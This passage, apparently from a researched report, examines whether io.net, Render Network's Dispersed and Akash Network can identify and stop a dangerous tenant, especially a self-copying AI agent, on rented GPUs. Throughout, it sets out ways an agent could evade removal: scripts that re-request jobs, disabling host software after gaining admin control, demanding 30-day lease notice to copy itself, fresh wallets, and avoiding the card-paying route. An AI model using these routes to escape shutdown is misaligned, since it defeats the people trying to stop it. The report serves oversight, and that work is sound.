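Shkreli was right that the headline total was far higher than the supply a customer could use, since Shadid's figure of 12,000 is about 2% of 564,306. The argument for 320 is weaker, because a GPU can be real and still be impossible to rent. In March the company was reluctant to let the public rent GPUs, for security reasons, according to IO Content Hub's *Scalability and The Currrent Focus of The Team*. According to notes from 24 April, creating clusters "now" worked, which suggests that it hadn't before. None of this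 shows that io.net created the fakes. When someone posted that Shkreli might be launching a competing product, Hushky replied that he thought io.net was "collateral damage in a personal situation".

io.net kept citing large GPU counts after the clean-up. A press release of 4 June, published in The Daily Hodl as *Solana-Backed AI DePIN Io.net Launches Its IO Summit Keynote* (2024), says that "hundreds of thousands of GPUs are accessible today". Six days later, io.net's explorer showed fewer than 20,000 GPUs that tenants could use.

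Shadid resigned on 9 June, effective immediately, two days before the token launched. He mentioned allegations about his past but gave no clear reason. io.net said it had planned the change for several months, so the resignation is poor evidence about the attack.

### What the episode says about removing a tenant

io.net was able to shut out machines belonging to a very large number of people without asking any of them. The forced update is the best evidence of this. The company changed what its servers would accept, and machines that didn't comply dropped out regardless of who owned them. Owning the hardware gave hosts no way to stay in.

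How quickly io.net acted depends on when one starts counting. Shadid's post came at least 25 days after the company learned of fake workers, ten days after the surge, and five days after the company, by his account, began expelling the attackers. Each period includes both the time it took to identify the fake machines and the time it took to cut them off. Identifying them probably took much longer. According to the notes from 3 April, the ban came quickly once a suspect had failed a heavy job.

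A dangerous tenant would be harder for io.net to detect than a fake GPU, but might be quicker to remove. A spoofed GPU fails to compute, while a harmful program runs normally for a paying customer. According to the same notes, io.net encrypts the data passing through its GPUs and doesn't intend to collect customers' data, so it would probably learn about a dangerous tenant through a complaint from somebody outside the company. If the complaint identified the tenant's account, io.net wouldn't have to sort through hundreds of thousands of machines and might be able to act much faster than it did in April. If the complaint gave only the internet address of a host's machine, the company would first have to find out who was renting it.

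In the spring of 2024 io.net was less prepared for bad customers than for bad hosts. Hushky said on 9 May that somebody could spend $10,000 to $30,000 on thousands of GPUs for two hours and "cause some real damage". The company wanted to be able to block such a person without KYC. It planned to do this with a product called IO ID, which would use Worldcoin's iris scans to check that each account belonged to a different person. io.net could then recognise a banned customer without knowing their name, but Hushky said the product was in its early stages.

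His example is also a reason to want a faster response than "within days". A tenant who needs the GPUs for two hours will finish long before a five-day clean-up does. The company would have to identify her and stop her containers within minutes.

io.net had strong reasons to act against the fakes. They brought in no revenue, they took rewards from honest hosts, and they threatened to embarrass the company just before its token launch. Even so, its interests weren't all on one side, since a high GPU count made the project look successful. Public criticism doesn't seem to have started the clean-up, because by Shadid's dates it was four days old when Shkreli posted his counts. A tenant who pays her bills is a harder case. Removing her costs the company money, and it may have nothing but a stranger's word that she is doing harm.

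The clean-up also did not keep all fake devices out. The explorer showed 817,992 devices in June, and it counted only devices that had connected within the previous 30 days, so all of them had connected after the clean-up. Some may have been honest newcomers or old hosts under new IDs. But on 5 July io.net stopped paying rewards for all Threadripper processors, including those of honest owners, after reports that people were faking them.

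io.net also began to require hosts to stake tokens, meaning to lock them up as a deposit, before they could earn rewards. In 2025 the stake for one of Apple's M4 computers was 200 IO, so a person with a thousand fakes would have needed 200,000 IO. This makes it expensive for a host to come back in large numbers. It does nothing about a tenant, who can return for the price of the hours she uses.

Cutting off a tenant's connection might not stop her program either. *Overview* describes a system in which traffic between the tenant's computer and the host's machine passes through an io.net server. If io.net closed that route, a human tenant would lose contact with her container, but an AI agent already running inside it might not need the route.

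A timed test could show whether io.net can act against a tenant as fast as it did against hosts. With the company's consent, a researcher could rent machines from twenty hosts and run a harmless program on each that reports the time to the researcher's server every second. A colleague would then send io.net an ordinary abuse complaint, without warning the staff who handle complaints. The researcher would record when the complaint arrived, when io.net identified the account, when it began refusing new jobs and when the last program stopped reporting, and would then try to rent again with a new email address and wallet. The hosts would have to confirm that the containers had stopped, because a program that had only lost its internet connection would also stop reporting.

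Records from a real case would be even better evidence if they included the same times, especially if the tenant was a valuable customer.

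## Who controls Render Network and its Dispersed compute service

Render Network offers two services. The older one turns artists' 3D scenes into finished images, and the newer one, Dispersed, runs almost any program that a tenant packs into a container. A foundation in the Cayman Islands has the contractual right to end any job on Dispersed at any time. It is less clear who runs the servers that would have to stop the job, because the contracts don't name their operator.

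### The Foundation, OTOY and the token holders

Jules Urbach, who leads the Los Angeles graphics-software company OTOY Inc., founded Render Network in 2017. OTOY handed stewardship of the network to the new Render Network Foundation in 2023. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Foundation recruits hosts, oversees their rewards, awards grants and manages the system of proposals for changing the network.

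OTOY still runs the network's largest service, the website where artists submit their scenes. A Render Network Foundation governance guide, apparently written in early 2023, lists OTOY's chief operating officer as a director of the Foundation, alongside two independent directors. Another partner, RenderLabs, is a for-profit company that started in early 2025 to pursue AI business.

Holders of the network's token, RENDER, have one vote per token on proposals. In April 2025 they approved a separate service for AI and general computing. The Foundation launched it as the Render Compute Network and later renamed it Dispersed, according to Dispersed (2026).

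### Why an AI agent would need Dispersed

On the original service, a tenant uploads a scene, meaning the shapes, materials, lights and camera positions that make up a picture or film. Hosts' machines turn it into images with one of three rendering engines: OTOY's OctaneRender, Redshift or Blender Cycles. The tenant chooses the scene and the engine but can't supply her own program. An AI agent needs a machine that will load its weights, run its code and connect to other computers, and a rendering engine isn't built to do that. An agent could use the service only if someone first found a flaw that let a scene file run hidden code.

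A customer can simply submit a program to Dispersed. Dispersed's *Secure, On-Demand Compute for AI Jobs* advertises that anything that needs a GPU and runs in a container will run there, and lists "agentic frameworks" among the uses. Customers reach hosts' machines through Docker or Kubernetes and may get administrator control over them. According to Dispersed's *Quick Start Guide for Node Operators*, a job can access anything the host's computer can access on its disk or over the network.

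Jobs on Dispersed are temporary by design, and the container shuts down when the program finishes. This may not stop an agent, because a program can request the next job. Dispersed's *From Render Farms to AI Compute* describes an artist whose small script sends Dispersed a signed request every day for a machine with one GPU, 16 processor cores and 32 GB of memory. The script runs on Cloudflare, a separate company. If Dispersed ended today's job, the script would request another tomorrow, so to stop the work, someone at Dispersed would also have to reject the script's requests.

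### Who runs the servers that assign jobs?

On the rendering service, the network scores hosts' machines and uses the scores to allocate jobs. OTOY runs the main website, so it can very probably refuse an artist's account or jobs there. But large customers can connect their own software directly to Render's programming interfaces (APIs), and the Foundation doesn't say whether OTOY runs those too.

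Hosts on this service install an application from "The Render Network Team", according to Render Network. The governance guide says the team runs the platform's everyday operations but doesn't say who employs it. The guide also calls OTOY the "parent company", so OTOY probably employed at least some of the team at the time.

A Dispersed host registers a machine using an API key and a program called disNet, keeps it online and waits for the network to send it jobs. Under the host terms of Dispersed (2026), which took effect on 6 May, a host who matches tenants with machines without written consent breaches the contract. Dispersed must therefore have something like a control server, run by somebody other than the hosts.

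The host terms don't establish who runs Dispersed. Jobs come from "the Network", which also means the Foundation wherever the context requires a legal entity. The Foundation is therefore formally the market operator, but it may pay OTOY, RenderLabs or another contractor to run the servers. Dispersed's *About Us* page credits "the people behind Render Network" without naming a company.

The list of software licences attached to the terms includes packages for setting up services on Amazon's cloud and on MongoDB Atlas, a hosted database. So part of Dispersed probably depends on ordinary cloud companies. But according to the list, this code drives the websites, and the software that assigns jobs may run somewhere else.

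Someone with an urgent complaint should write to the Foundation and OTOY at the same time and ask each who can log in to the server that assigns jobs. The Foundation has the clearest right to order a job stopped, but OTOY may employ the people who can stop it.

### The Dispersed terms in the order of a job

Hosts apply to join a waitlist, and the Foundation decides whom to admit. The application includes a benchmark and a speed test, and the machine needs at least 64 GB of memory, according to Render Network's *Render Compute Network GPU Compute Node Waitlist FAQ*. Hosts must also give their name, email address, birth date, nationality and home address. They breach the terms if they connect a machine without approval or if they offer a machine rented from another provider without the Foundation's permission. Until May 2026, only hosts in the United States and Canada could join.

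The tenant has a separate agreement, the user terms of Dispersed (2026), which took effect on 21 May. She must provide her full legal name, email address, nationality and home address. The Foundation may also ask for government identification, and may suspend her immediately if she doesn't provide it.

She then pays by credit card, debit card, gift code or "similar method". The terms don't list cryptocurrency, which is an obstacle for an agent that has only cryptocurrency. The agent could try to buy a gift code from someone or negotiate with the Network, which can agree to other arrangements.

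The Network charges the tenant's card when payment is due, and the terms don't mention a prepaid balance. If a payment fails, the Network has the right to suspend her service, but somebody may still have to decide to do it, whereas Vast.ai's billing system acts automatically.

Tenants don't pay hosts directly either. The network takes a 5% fee on completed jobs, uses the rest of the money to buy and destroy RENDER tokens, and pays hosts in newly issued ones. The network has also kept a "freeze authority" over RENDER, which on Solana is the power to stop a particular account from moving its tokens. The Foundation could perhaps use this power against a host who took part in abuse, but freezing tokens wouldn't affect a tenant who pays by card.

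Once the job is running, the Network can end it at any time, with or without cause and without telling the host first. It can do this manually or automatically. The Network must tell the tenant by email that it has ended the job, and reimburse her if it had no cause.

The host terms define "cause" entirely in terms of the host's own conduct, so if the Network ends a job because the tenant is dangerous, the host still gets paid for the part their machine completed. A host who becomes suspicious eight hours into a ten-hour job gets 80% of the reward if the Network ends it, but a host who unplugs the machine gets nothing for the job and loses reputation score. Hosts are therefore better off asking the Network to end a suspicious job than ending it themselves.

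The user terms also let either the host or the Network suspend a tenant immediately on suspicion alone. They can act "in their sole and absolute discretion", and the tenant gives up any claim for losses. (The host terms make no exception for a host who uses this right, so it could still cost him his reward.)

The suspected conduct must be an "Unpermitted Use", which means accessing a host's computer for any purpose except running compute jobs. An agent that breaks out of its container to read the host's files clearly qualifies. An agent that stays in its container and defrauds strangers by email may not, because it is only running the job the tenant submitted. The Foundation could still rely on a separate ban on illegal use, or end the job without giving a reason.

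Suspension removes the tenant's access to the host's computer, the network or both, but it might not stop a program that is already running. A complaint should therefore ask the Foundation to end the job as well as suspend the account.

### What the Foundation could tell an investigator

Both sets of terms let the Foundation give data to the police, other officials or third parties, which could include a victim. But the user terms allow disclosure to enforce the agreement only "as User believes is reasonably necessary". Taken literally, this would let a suspected tenant decide whether the Foundation could report her. The host terms have the same wording with "Operator" in place of "User", so it is probably a drafting mistake. The privacy notice attached to the terms is clearer, and lists complying with law enforcement requests among the reasons for using personal data.

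The Foundation may have little to disclose about what a program did. Dispersed advertises that its customers' systems are not "monitored, logged, or compromised". The host terms make hosts responsible for monitoring what tenants do on their machines, but also prohibit them from keeping any data or network traffic from a job. A host who follows both rules may notice an attack but have no record of it to hand over.

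The Foundation probably knows at least which host ran which job and for how long, because it needs this information to calculate rewards. That would help an investigator who has only the IP address of a host's machine.

### What a wrongly removed tenant could do

Cayman law governs both agreements. A tenant who objects to her removal must first write to the Foundation and wait up to 30 days for an informal settlement. She can then take most disputes to a single arbitrator in Grand Cayman, and can argue by phone or video if she claims less than $50,000. The Grand Court of the Cayman Islands hears disputes that fall outside arbitration, except small claims. The Foundation's liability is limited to $1,000 unless she can show conduct such as fraud, gross negligence or intentional misconduct.

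The Foundation therefore risks very little by removing someone over a plausible complaint. An innocent researcher removed by mistake may lose a week's work and have no practical remedy, but strangers may suffer much more if the Foundation leaves a dangerous agent running. These clauses don't bind a victim who never signed up, though she may have trouble getting a court in her own country to act against a Cayman body.

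### Does the Foundation know who its tenants are?

Dispersed's host terms appear to contradict themselves on whether tenants are vetted. In an early passage, hosts accept that neither the Foundation nor OTOY represents that it has vetted tenants, some of whom may be "bad actors". Near the end, the Foundation agrees to use reasonable efforts to check every tenant's identity and background before granting access. The user terms require the identity data for such a check.

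The passages are compatible if the first is about liability. The Foundation can check tenants without promising hosts that it has, which protects it if a bad tenant gets through. The user terms support this reading because they contain a similar pair of statements about hosts. Tenants accept that nobody claims to have vetted the hosts, and the Foundation then agrees to make reasonable efforts to check them.

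The check on tenants may still be weak. A person or a program can type a name, email address, nationality and home address into a form. Dispersed advertises that customers can sign up in minutes and run their first workload the same day, which leaves little time for a manual background check. The payment card is probably a better safeguard, since a bank has usually identified the cardholder, but a tenant with a gift code may not need a card.

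### Tenants who arrive through another company

Under the host terms, people who use Dispersed through another company's service are also tenants. Read literally, the Foundation's promise to check every tenant therefore covers them. In practice, the Foundation may see only that company's account.

One such company could be Manifest Network. In a post about a conference, Dispersed (2026) described a demonstration by Manifest Network and Sarson Funds of "AI agents hiring GPUs". Their applications run several GPU tasks for each query and choose the cheapest suitable hardware across networks. A customer of one of these legitimate products could rent a Dispersed machine without opening an account with Dispersed.

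If that customer turned out to be dangerous, the Foundation could end the job it had identified. To keep her from returning, it would need help from the company she came through. Otherwise, it could only cut off the company, and if the company had 500 customers, 499 would lose service because of one. Software that chooses among networks might also send a refused task to a different marketplace.

Under the user terms, a tenant needs the Foundation's written consent before letting anyone else use the network, which gives the Foundation some leverage. As a condition of consent, it could require the tenant to keep identity records and answer abuse complaints within an hour, for example. The terms don't say whether it sets such conditions.

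An undated Render Network Foundation form for hosts describes an arrangement that gave away even more control. The first external client, io.net, would run a Docker container on hosts' machines, and that container would be allowed to add more containers for each cluster. io.net could then decide whose programs ran on a Render host's machine, and Render might not know which tenant was behind a particular container. If Render ended io.net's main container, the others might keep running, depending on how io.net's software had started them.

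### Token votes and the directors' powers

Token holders can change the network's rules, and they elect and remove the Render Network Foundation's directors, but they vote too slowly to decide whether to stop a particular job. Under the Foundation's governance guide, an ordinary proposal goes through 21 days of discussion, a three-day vote, at least one day of review by the Render Network Team, a six-day vote and a two-day period in which the directors can reject it. This takes at least 33 days, even if a moderator approves the initial idea immediately. An emergency proposal has only 24 hours of discussion, but needs votes from a third of all tokens to reach the review.

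The directors can act without waiting for a vote on a proposal, as long as they don't contradict an approved proposal, the bylaws or the Foundation's articles. They can also hold an emergency meeting without notice or a quorum if there is an imminent security threat to the network, the token holders or the Foundation. An agent that attacks only outsiders might not count as such a threat, but the Foundation can end a job under the Dispersed terms without an emergency meeting.

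If token holders passed a proposal to protect a tenant, such as one against removing AI agents, a majority of the directors could also reject it within two days on the grounds that it would harm the Foundation's reputation. Token holders could then replace the directors, but the tenant's job would probably be over by that time. The guide predates Dispersed and the token's move to Solana, so the current procedure may be different.

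Someone reporting a dangerous program would therefore need to persuade the Foundation's staff and directors. They can't reasonably say that the decision belongs to thousands of token holders.

### From a right to a working stop command

The May 2026 terms are strong evidence of what the Foundation is allowed to do, but weaker evidence of what it can do in practice outside working hours. Neither the terms nor Dispersed's public guides describe a case in which the Foundation removed a tenant.

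| Action on Dispersed | What the terms establish | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping out a host | Every host needs the Foundation's approval | How quickly it can disconnect a host it has already approved |
| Refusing a new tenant | She must supply identity data | Whether anyone checks the data before her first job |
| Ending a running job | The Network may do so at any time | Who can send the command, and how long it takes |
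| Suspending a tenant | Suspicion is enough | Whether her containers stop too |
| Keeping her out | The Foundation may refuse her access | Whether it would recognise her under a new name or behind another company |

Some features of Dispersed suggest that it has a stop command. Tenants can end their own jobs, and the terms provide for the network's software to end jobs automatically. If the software can do this, the people who run it very probably can too. The automatic shutdown that Dispersed advertises is weaker evidence, because a container normally stops by itself when its program finishes.

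Even a working command might fail against a hostile program. The host terms warn that tenants may gain administrative control of a host's computer. A program with that control could disable disNet, and the machine would then stop receiving orders from the network. Only the host could then be sure of stopping the program, by disconnecting the machine. The Foundation would have to contact the host, and it should have an email address and a home address from the host's identity check.

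## What Overclock Labs can and cannot stop on Akash Network

If a tenant on Akash Network holds her own key, Overclock Labs needs the host's help to stop her program, whereas on Dispersed the Foundation needs a host's help only if its own stop command fails. If the Akash tenant pays by card instead, Overclock Labs can very probably end her program by itself.

Overclock Labs, Inc. is a Delaware corporation based in San Francisco. According to Blockworks' *Akash Network Token Transparency Filing*, it owns Akash's trademarks, web domains and some private tools, while the marketplace's code is open source. Greg Osuri, Overclock's founder and chief executive, is a director of the Decentralized Cloud Foundation, a Cayman Islands body that funds community programmes, and sits on the steering committee that advises on changes to the network. The filing names four members of that committee, all of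 whom work for Overclock.

### An Akash lease, step by step

Validators run the computers behind Akash's blockchain and lock up its token, AKT, as a guarantee of good behaviour. The blockchain handles orders, bids, leases and payments. Tenants' programs run on hosts' machines, outside the blockchain, according to Akash Network's *Akash on Shared Security*.

The blockchain acts on each step only when the right person has signed it. The tenant signs the order, which also puts her money in escrow. Each host signs his bids with his own key, and the tenant signs her acceptance of a bid. She then sends the manifest directly to that host.

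Overclock takes part only if the tenant uses Console, the website for customers who pay by card. Console then signs for the tenant at each step that needs her signature.

| Step | Tenant pays by card through Console | Tenant holds her own key |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Console signs it | She signs it |
| Bids | Hosts sign them | Hosts sign them |
| Lease | Console signs the acceptance and the blockchain records it | She signs the acceptance and the blockchain records it |
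| Escrow | Console turns her card payment into credit | She deposits money from her wallet |
| Manifest | Console's software sends it to the host | Her own software sends it to the host |
| Container | The host starts it | The host starts it |
| Early closure | Console or the host | She or the host |

### Tenants who pay by card

A Console customer signs in with an email address and password, or through another company's login, and never sees a wallet. *Console Split*, an April 2026 Akash Network proposal, describes the "managed-wallet infrastructure" behind these accounts. The customer has no key, so Console's servers must be able to sign transactions for her. Overclock almost certainly runs those servers, because it owns Akash's domains and its contract with home hosts incorporates Console's terms of service.

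The blockchain lets a tenant close her lease at any time. It checks only the signature, so it processes the closure the same way whether the customer or an Overclock employee wanted it. A closure should take effect within seconds, and the host's software then removes the container.

The employee would have to close the customer's deployment, which is the standing request behind her lease. According to Akash Network's *Resource Reclamation*, closing the deployment ends both, but if the tenant's side closes only the lease, the deployment stays open and the blockchain automatically posts a new order. Someone who complains to Overclock should therefore ask it to close all of the customer's deployments and suspend her account so that she can't open new ones.

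This is a deduction from how the signatures work. Akash Network's proposals don't describe Overclock using the power against a customer, or a tool that would let support staff use it at any hour.

Stopping a customer's payments is slower, as it is on Vast.ai. Console can charge her card automatically when her balance falls below a level she has chosen. In its *Client Engineering Q4 2025 / Q1 2026 Funding Proposal Part I*, which sought money for this feature, Overclock Labs said card users would "never experience unexpected downtime". Overclock would have to switch the feature off for a dangerous customer. Even that might not be enough, because since October 2025 any funded account has been able to pay into a deployment's escrow (Murty, 2025, *Akash Mainnet 14*). A friend, or the customer herself using a separate wallet, could perhaps keep the program running after Overclock stopped charging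 her card.

Overclock can also keep a card customer from moving her balance to another wallet. Console uses her card payment to buy AKT, which the blockchain converts into ACT, a credit worth about one dollar. Akash Network's *Burn Mint Equilibrium On Akash* explains that nobody can send ACT to another person, but its owner can convert it back into AKT and choose which wallet receives it. A self-custodial tenant can do this in a single transaction and start again under a new address, but a card customer needs Console to sign the conversion.

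Overclock Labs has much less power over what a customer does after it bans her from Console. She could open another Console account with a new email address and card, and Console gives new customers trial credit. She could also buy AKT elsewhere and rent from the same hosts without a Console account, because the ban doesn't cover the rest of Akash.

### The figure of 85%

In its April 2026 proposal, Akash Network wrote that over 85% of spending on Console came from customers who pay by credit card. This figure doesn't show what share of all workloads on Akash Overclock can stop, because it leaves out everyone who rents without Console, such as tenants who type commands or use software from other developers.

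Converting the 85% into a share of all spending on Akash requires knowing how much of that spending goes through Console, which the proposal doesn't include. If Console handled half, its card customers would account for about 43% of spending on Akash, and if it handled a fifth, 17%.

An analyst could probably estimate the real share from the blockchain. Under Akash Network's design for ACT, each purchase of credit records which wallet supplied the AKT and whose balance received the credit. Someone who identified Console's wallets could add up the credit they paid for and compare it with the total sold.

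The 85% is also a share of spending, not of customers. If one company spends $85,000 by card and a hundred people spend $150 each from their own wallets, 85% of the money comes from cards, but only one customer in 101 pays by card.

Even an exact figure for the share of ordinary customers who go through Overclock Labs would be a poor guide to the share of AI agents that do, because an agent that wants to avoid shutdown has a reason to avoid the company that can shut it down.

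### Tenants who hold their own keys

Console used to serve both kinds of tenant. The 2026 proposal, which Akash Network now marks as final, moves wallet users to a separate application called Console Air. Console Air has no email sign-up, card payments or managed balance. The tenant signs every transaction with a wallet program such as Keplr and pays from the wallet into escrow.

Overclock could take down the Console Air website or make it reject a particular wallet. The tenant could then use the command line, another developer's application or her own copy of Console Air, which is open source. Her existing leases would continue because they don't depend on the website.

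Only the tenant and the host can close such a lease directly. The host's closing transaction normally takes effect immediately and without warning. The blockchain then pauses the tenant's request, and the tenant must send a command to reopen bidding. An agent that checks its own leases could do this within seconds, while a sleeping person may not do it until morning.

A tenant who loses her machine on Akash still has to find another, which could take longer than the network's typical bidding times suggest. In *Akash Network*, their review for SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Nishball and Patel report that they couldn't rent an H200 or an H100, both Nvidia data-centre chips, and that requests for several cheaper GPUs also got no bids. If the machine she lost was scarce, she may wait hours for a replacement or never find one. An agent that can run on ordinary processors or an unpopular GPU will have an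 easier time.

In June 2026 Akash Network completed a change that lets a tenant prevent the host from closing a lease immediately. A tenant can now require a notice period, from one hour to 30 days under the default limits, and hosts who don't accept it can't bid. To close such a lease, the host must give notice and wait, and the blockchain rejects his closing transaction until the period ends. Payments continue at the full rate during that time, and the tenant may leave whenever she likes.

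Akash Network introduced the notice period partly to give tenants time to move before a host replaces hardware. But the proposal makes no exception for abuse, so an agent could ask for 30 days' notice in every order and have a month's warning to copy itself elsewhere.

The host can get around this because the rule applies to the lease, and the blockchain can't keep a container running on his machine. He can delete the container or disconnect the machine while the lease is still open. This may damage his reputation and lead to a dispute over payment, but it stops the program. Someone who complains to a host should therefore ask him to stop the container immediately, whether or not he can close the lease. If they need evidence, they should ask him to copy the data first.

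Console signs as the tenant for customers who pay by card, so the notice period doesn't bind Overclock when it acts for them. Overclock could end such a customer's lease on the blockchain even when the host would have to leave it open for weeks.

Overclock can probably help most in stopping a self-custodial tenant by finding the hosts. Anyone can look up a wallet's leases on the blockchain, but Overclock's support staff are more likely than a stranger to know whom to call. The SemiAnalysis review counted "a supposed 64 active providers", so contacting every host on Akash would have taken a morning at that time. The request would stop the tenant only if every host agreed, and only until the tenant made a new wallet.

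### Homenode, AkashML and AkashChat

Homenode lets people rent out a gaming computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090 or 5090 from home. Overclock Labs' *Terms of Service* (2026) allows the company to close a host's account with or without cause, remove the device and stop the rewards, all without notice. Grounds for stopping rewards include misreporting hardware, which also led io.net to remove machines in 2024. The terms also exclude people under American sanctions.

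A removed host has little recourse. Delaware law governs the contract, most disputes go to arbitration in New York, and Overclock's liability is capped at $100 or six months of the host's payments to the company, whichever is greater.

The contract is with hosts, but Homenode may also give Overclock power over tenants. The home machines join a "regional Akash Cluster" and run software that Overclock supplies. In its funding proposal, Overclock promised that home hosts wouldn't have to deal with Kubernetes or the blockchain, so somebody else has to do that work. If Overclock does it, its staff can probably delete a container on a home machine even when the tenant is self-custodial. Neither the terms nor the funding proposal establishes who administers the clusters, so this is the first thing to ask Overclock about a program on a Homenode machine.

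AkashML, which the project launched in late November 2025, runs open AI models that customers can send requests to (Javed, *Q4 2025 Report*). AkashChat offers models through a chat window. Akash Network's *Terms of Service* (2025) for AkashChat allow the operator to review content and suspend or close accounts. But people can also use AkashChat anonymously, with limits based on their IP address, so a blocked user may be able to return from a different connection.

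A customer refused by these services loses access to the model. An agent that relies on AkashML for inference would stop working until it switched to one of the many other suppliers. The refusal would not affect an agent that keeps its own weights on a leased machine.

### Software, money and votes

Overclock does most of the work on Akash's code. It could write a command that closes a chosen tenant's leases, but it would then have to get the command adopted.

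Changing the blockchain's own software requires a vote of AKT holders, after which validators install the new version. This can take about a week once the code is ready. Akash Network's *Akash Mainnet 14 Upgrade* (2025) went to voters on 20 October, and the upgrade was due on 28 October. It also introduced a faster procedure for urgent proposals. Akash Network's earlier *Akash Mainnet 11 Upgrade* (2024) won 99.99% of votes on a turnout of more than 90%, but votes on routine upgrades are weak evidence of how holders would vote on expelling somebody. A rule against one wallet would also be useless by the time it took effect, because an agent could have made a new wallet on the first day of voting.

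Akash has also added smart contracts, small programs that run on the blockchain. Javed writes that they let the developers update the network without weeks of coordination. Overclock still can't add one by itself, because only Akash's voting system has permission to upload them, according to Blockworks.

A single validator can leave a tenant's transaction out of a block, but the next validator can include it. A group with more than a third of the voting power could keep the tenant out by rejecting every block that contained her transactions, because a block needs approval from more than two-thirds. Her running containers would continue at least until the escrow ran out. The network also has an emergency halt, which stops the sale of new ACT credit when the AKT behind it is worth less than 90% of the credit outstanding. The halt applies to every tenant at once, so it can't be used to refuse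 a particular one.

Overclock probably has more influence through the software that hosts install. It could add a list of wallets to refuse, and hosts who updated would stop bidding on those wallets' orders. A host could remove the list, though, because the code is currently open.

A proposal from Akash Network would discourage hosts from deleting the list of refused wallets. It sorts hosts into five levels of trust, and all but the lowest would have to run an official version of the software, signed with a key that token holders have approved. A host who deleted the list would drop to the lowest level and might lose customers. That host could still take jobs, and refused tenants would know to try hosts at that level.

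The same proposal would require hosts above the lowest level to respond to reports of critical incidents, within one hour at the top level and within 72 hours at the second-lowest. But it defines a critical incident as one that affects tenants' workloads or the network's security, so if a host's machine were attacking a bank, the bank's complaint might fall into the slower category, where the deadlines range from four hours to seven days.

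Token holders have some control over Overclock because it asks them to pay for engineering from a community fund, which receives part of the AKT the network issues. The company requested $287,651 for work that included Homenode and Console's automatic card charges. Polkachu (2026), a site that republishes the proposals, lists a further engineering request, for $485,767, a third of which is a buffer against swings in the price of AKT. If holders disliked how Overclock treated tenants, they could reject its next request, but those tenants would have left long before then.

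Akash Network's *Akash Inflation & Community Pool Update Proposal* (2026), which the core team put forward in May, would raise the fund's share of newly issued AKT from 50% to 70% and cut the maximum rate of new issue from 8% a year to 4%. At the maximum rates, the fund would receive 2.8 new AKT a year for every 100 in existence, down from 4, so it would have less new AKT for the developers despite its larger share.

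Overclock also lacks a majority on the Foundation's board, where two of the five directors are Overclock executives and the other three come from Cayman firms that specialise in compliance. In October 2025, token holders approved $657,250 for the Foundation's expenses, with 83% in favour and a turnout of just under half. According to Akash Network's *Decentralized Cloud Foundation Operational Expenses* (2025), the Foundation would administer funds and protocol development would not change. The Foundation pays some of the people who could stop a program, but it doesn't seem to hold any credential for stopping one itself.

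### The move to Solana

The best evidence of Overclock's influence is Akash's decision to give up its own blockchain. The Block reported that Osuri announced the decision in October 2025, before anyone had chosen a replacement. In December, Akash Network invited other blockchains to apply, named Overclock the "primary evaluator", and told applicants to contact Osuri on X or Telegram. Token holders eventually approved Solana with 97% in favour, a result that *Akash Network Is Moving Its AI Cloud From Its Own Blockchain* (Daodu, 2026) called overwhelming.

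Overclock's founder set Akash's direction, and the voters agreed to it about a year later. This is considerable power over the network's future, but the process is far too slow to use against a tenant.

Akash Network's press release *Akash Announces Migration to Solana* (2 November 2026) confirmed the move and gave it 24 months, until about November 2028. Technical planning has begun. Leases should keep working as they do now until the marketplace itself moves.

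After the move, Solana's validators will process Akash's transactions, and holders of Solana's token, SOL, will vote on the blockchain's basic rules. A few large holders can sway those votes. In August 2026 a proposal on SOL's inflation passed with 67%, just over the two-thirds it needed. Protos' *Kraken tips Solana’s razor-thin inflation vote* calculates that the proposal would have failed if the crypto exchange Kraken had voted the other way. But these votes concern Solana as a whole, and SOL holders are unlikely to take an interest in one GPU lease.

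Overclock's control over an individual tenant will depend on details that the press release doesn't include. A program on Solana can have an upgrade authority, a key that lets its holder replace the program's code. If Overclock holds that key for the marketplace, it could add a stop command within hours and without a vote. If a voting system holds the key, little changes, because adding the command would still require a vote. If nobody holds it, nobody could add the command.

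Whoever creates the new version of AKT could keep the power to freeze tokens, as Render Network did with RENDER on Solana. A freeze might stop a tenant who holds her own keys from paying for her next machine. Overclock can't block such payments today. The freeze probably wouldn't affect money already in escrow, and she could get around it if Akash also accepted other tokens.

AKT holders will exchange their old tokens for new ones, one for one, through a dedicated portal. If the portal runs on a company's server, the company could refuse to exchange tokens from a particular wallet. Overclock's control will depend on the upgrade key, the freeze power and the portal's operator, which readers can look for in the technical plan when Akash publishes it.

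### The argument over a route without a gatekeeper

Akash Network calls the self-custodial route a defining property of the network and describes Console Air as having "no gatekeeping layer between the user and the chain". It argues that removing the route would look like a retreat from the project's principles, and that leaving it to outside developers would risk an unmaintained application. It also argues that an application with no accounts or card payments gives attackers less to break into.

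The proposal leaves out some arguments for having no gatekeeper. A company that can stop a dangerous tenant can also stop a harmless one, by mistake or under pressure from a government or a big customer. A thief with an employee's password could stop thousands of tenants at once. A marketplace that requires a bank card excludes people who don't have one or whose bank blocks payments abroad. On Akash, a researcher wrongly rejected by one host can go to another, and no single company can end her work. Hosts can still refuse jobs they find abhorrent.

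The objection is that this protection works just as well for an AI agent that nobody authorised. The agent has no passport or bank account, but it doesn't need them on this route. It can run if a single host accepts the job, even if 63 others refuse. Each host sees only his own machine and earns money by accepting, while the harm falls on strangers who never agreed to the risk.

A host who agrees to run a workload may not know what it does. Akash Network's verification proposal includes a category for machines with an encrypted area that the host can't inspect. The encryption protects a hospital's patient records, but it would also hide an agent's activity.

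In 2023, a team within the project asked the community fund for about $50,000 to build better tools for hosts, and listed the lack of content moderation as a major problem that could lead to "inappropriate or harmful material". Akash Network's *Praetor (Provider Client) Funding* says the tools would let a host reject chosen wallets and ban chosen container images. These tools work against a tenant who keeps the same wallet and image, but an agent can easily change both. The newer verification proposal checks hosts on behalf of tenants but includes no checks on tenants.

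Akash's case holds up reasonably well for ordinary abuse. Finding a new host every day takes a spammer considerable effort, and the spammer may go elsewhere. The objection is much stronger for an agent that copies itself, because it can start again from one surviving copy and repeated moves don't discourage it.

Whether people can remove an agent from Akash depends largely on how many hosts there are. With 64 hosts and few good GPUs to spare, a determined group could phone every host and might remove the agent in a day or two. They couldn't do that with ten thousand Homenode machines in people's homes, unless Overclock administers those machines, in which case Overclock could decide which tenants run on them.

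## Court orders and other legal process against market operators

A market operator that can stop a tenant's program may refuse to, or may want a judge to take responsibility for the decision. American courts can act quickly. In June 2026, a federal court in Florida granted Microsoft a restraining order against five unidentified defendants one day after the company sued them, according to court papers listed in Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026).

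A fast court order helps only if it reaches someone with the credential to stop the program. Some of the usual legal tools yield information but don't stop the program. Others target the tenant and bind the operator only under certain conditions.

### From complaint to compliance

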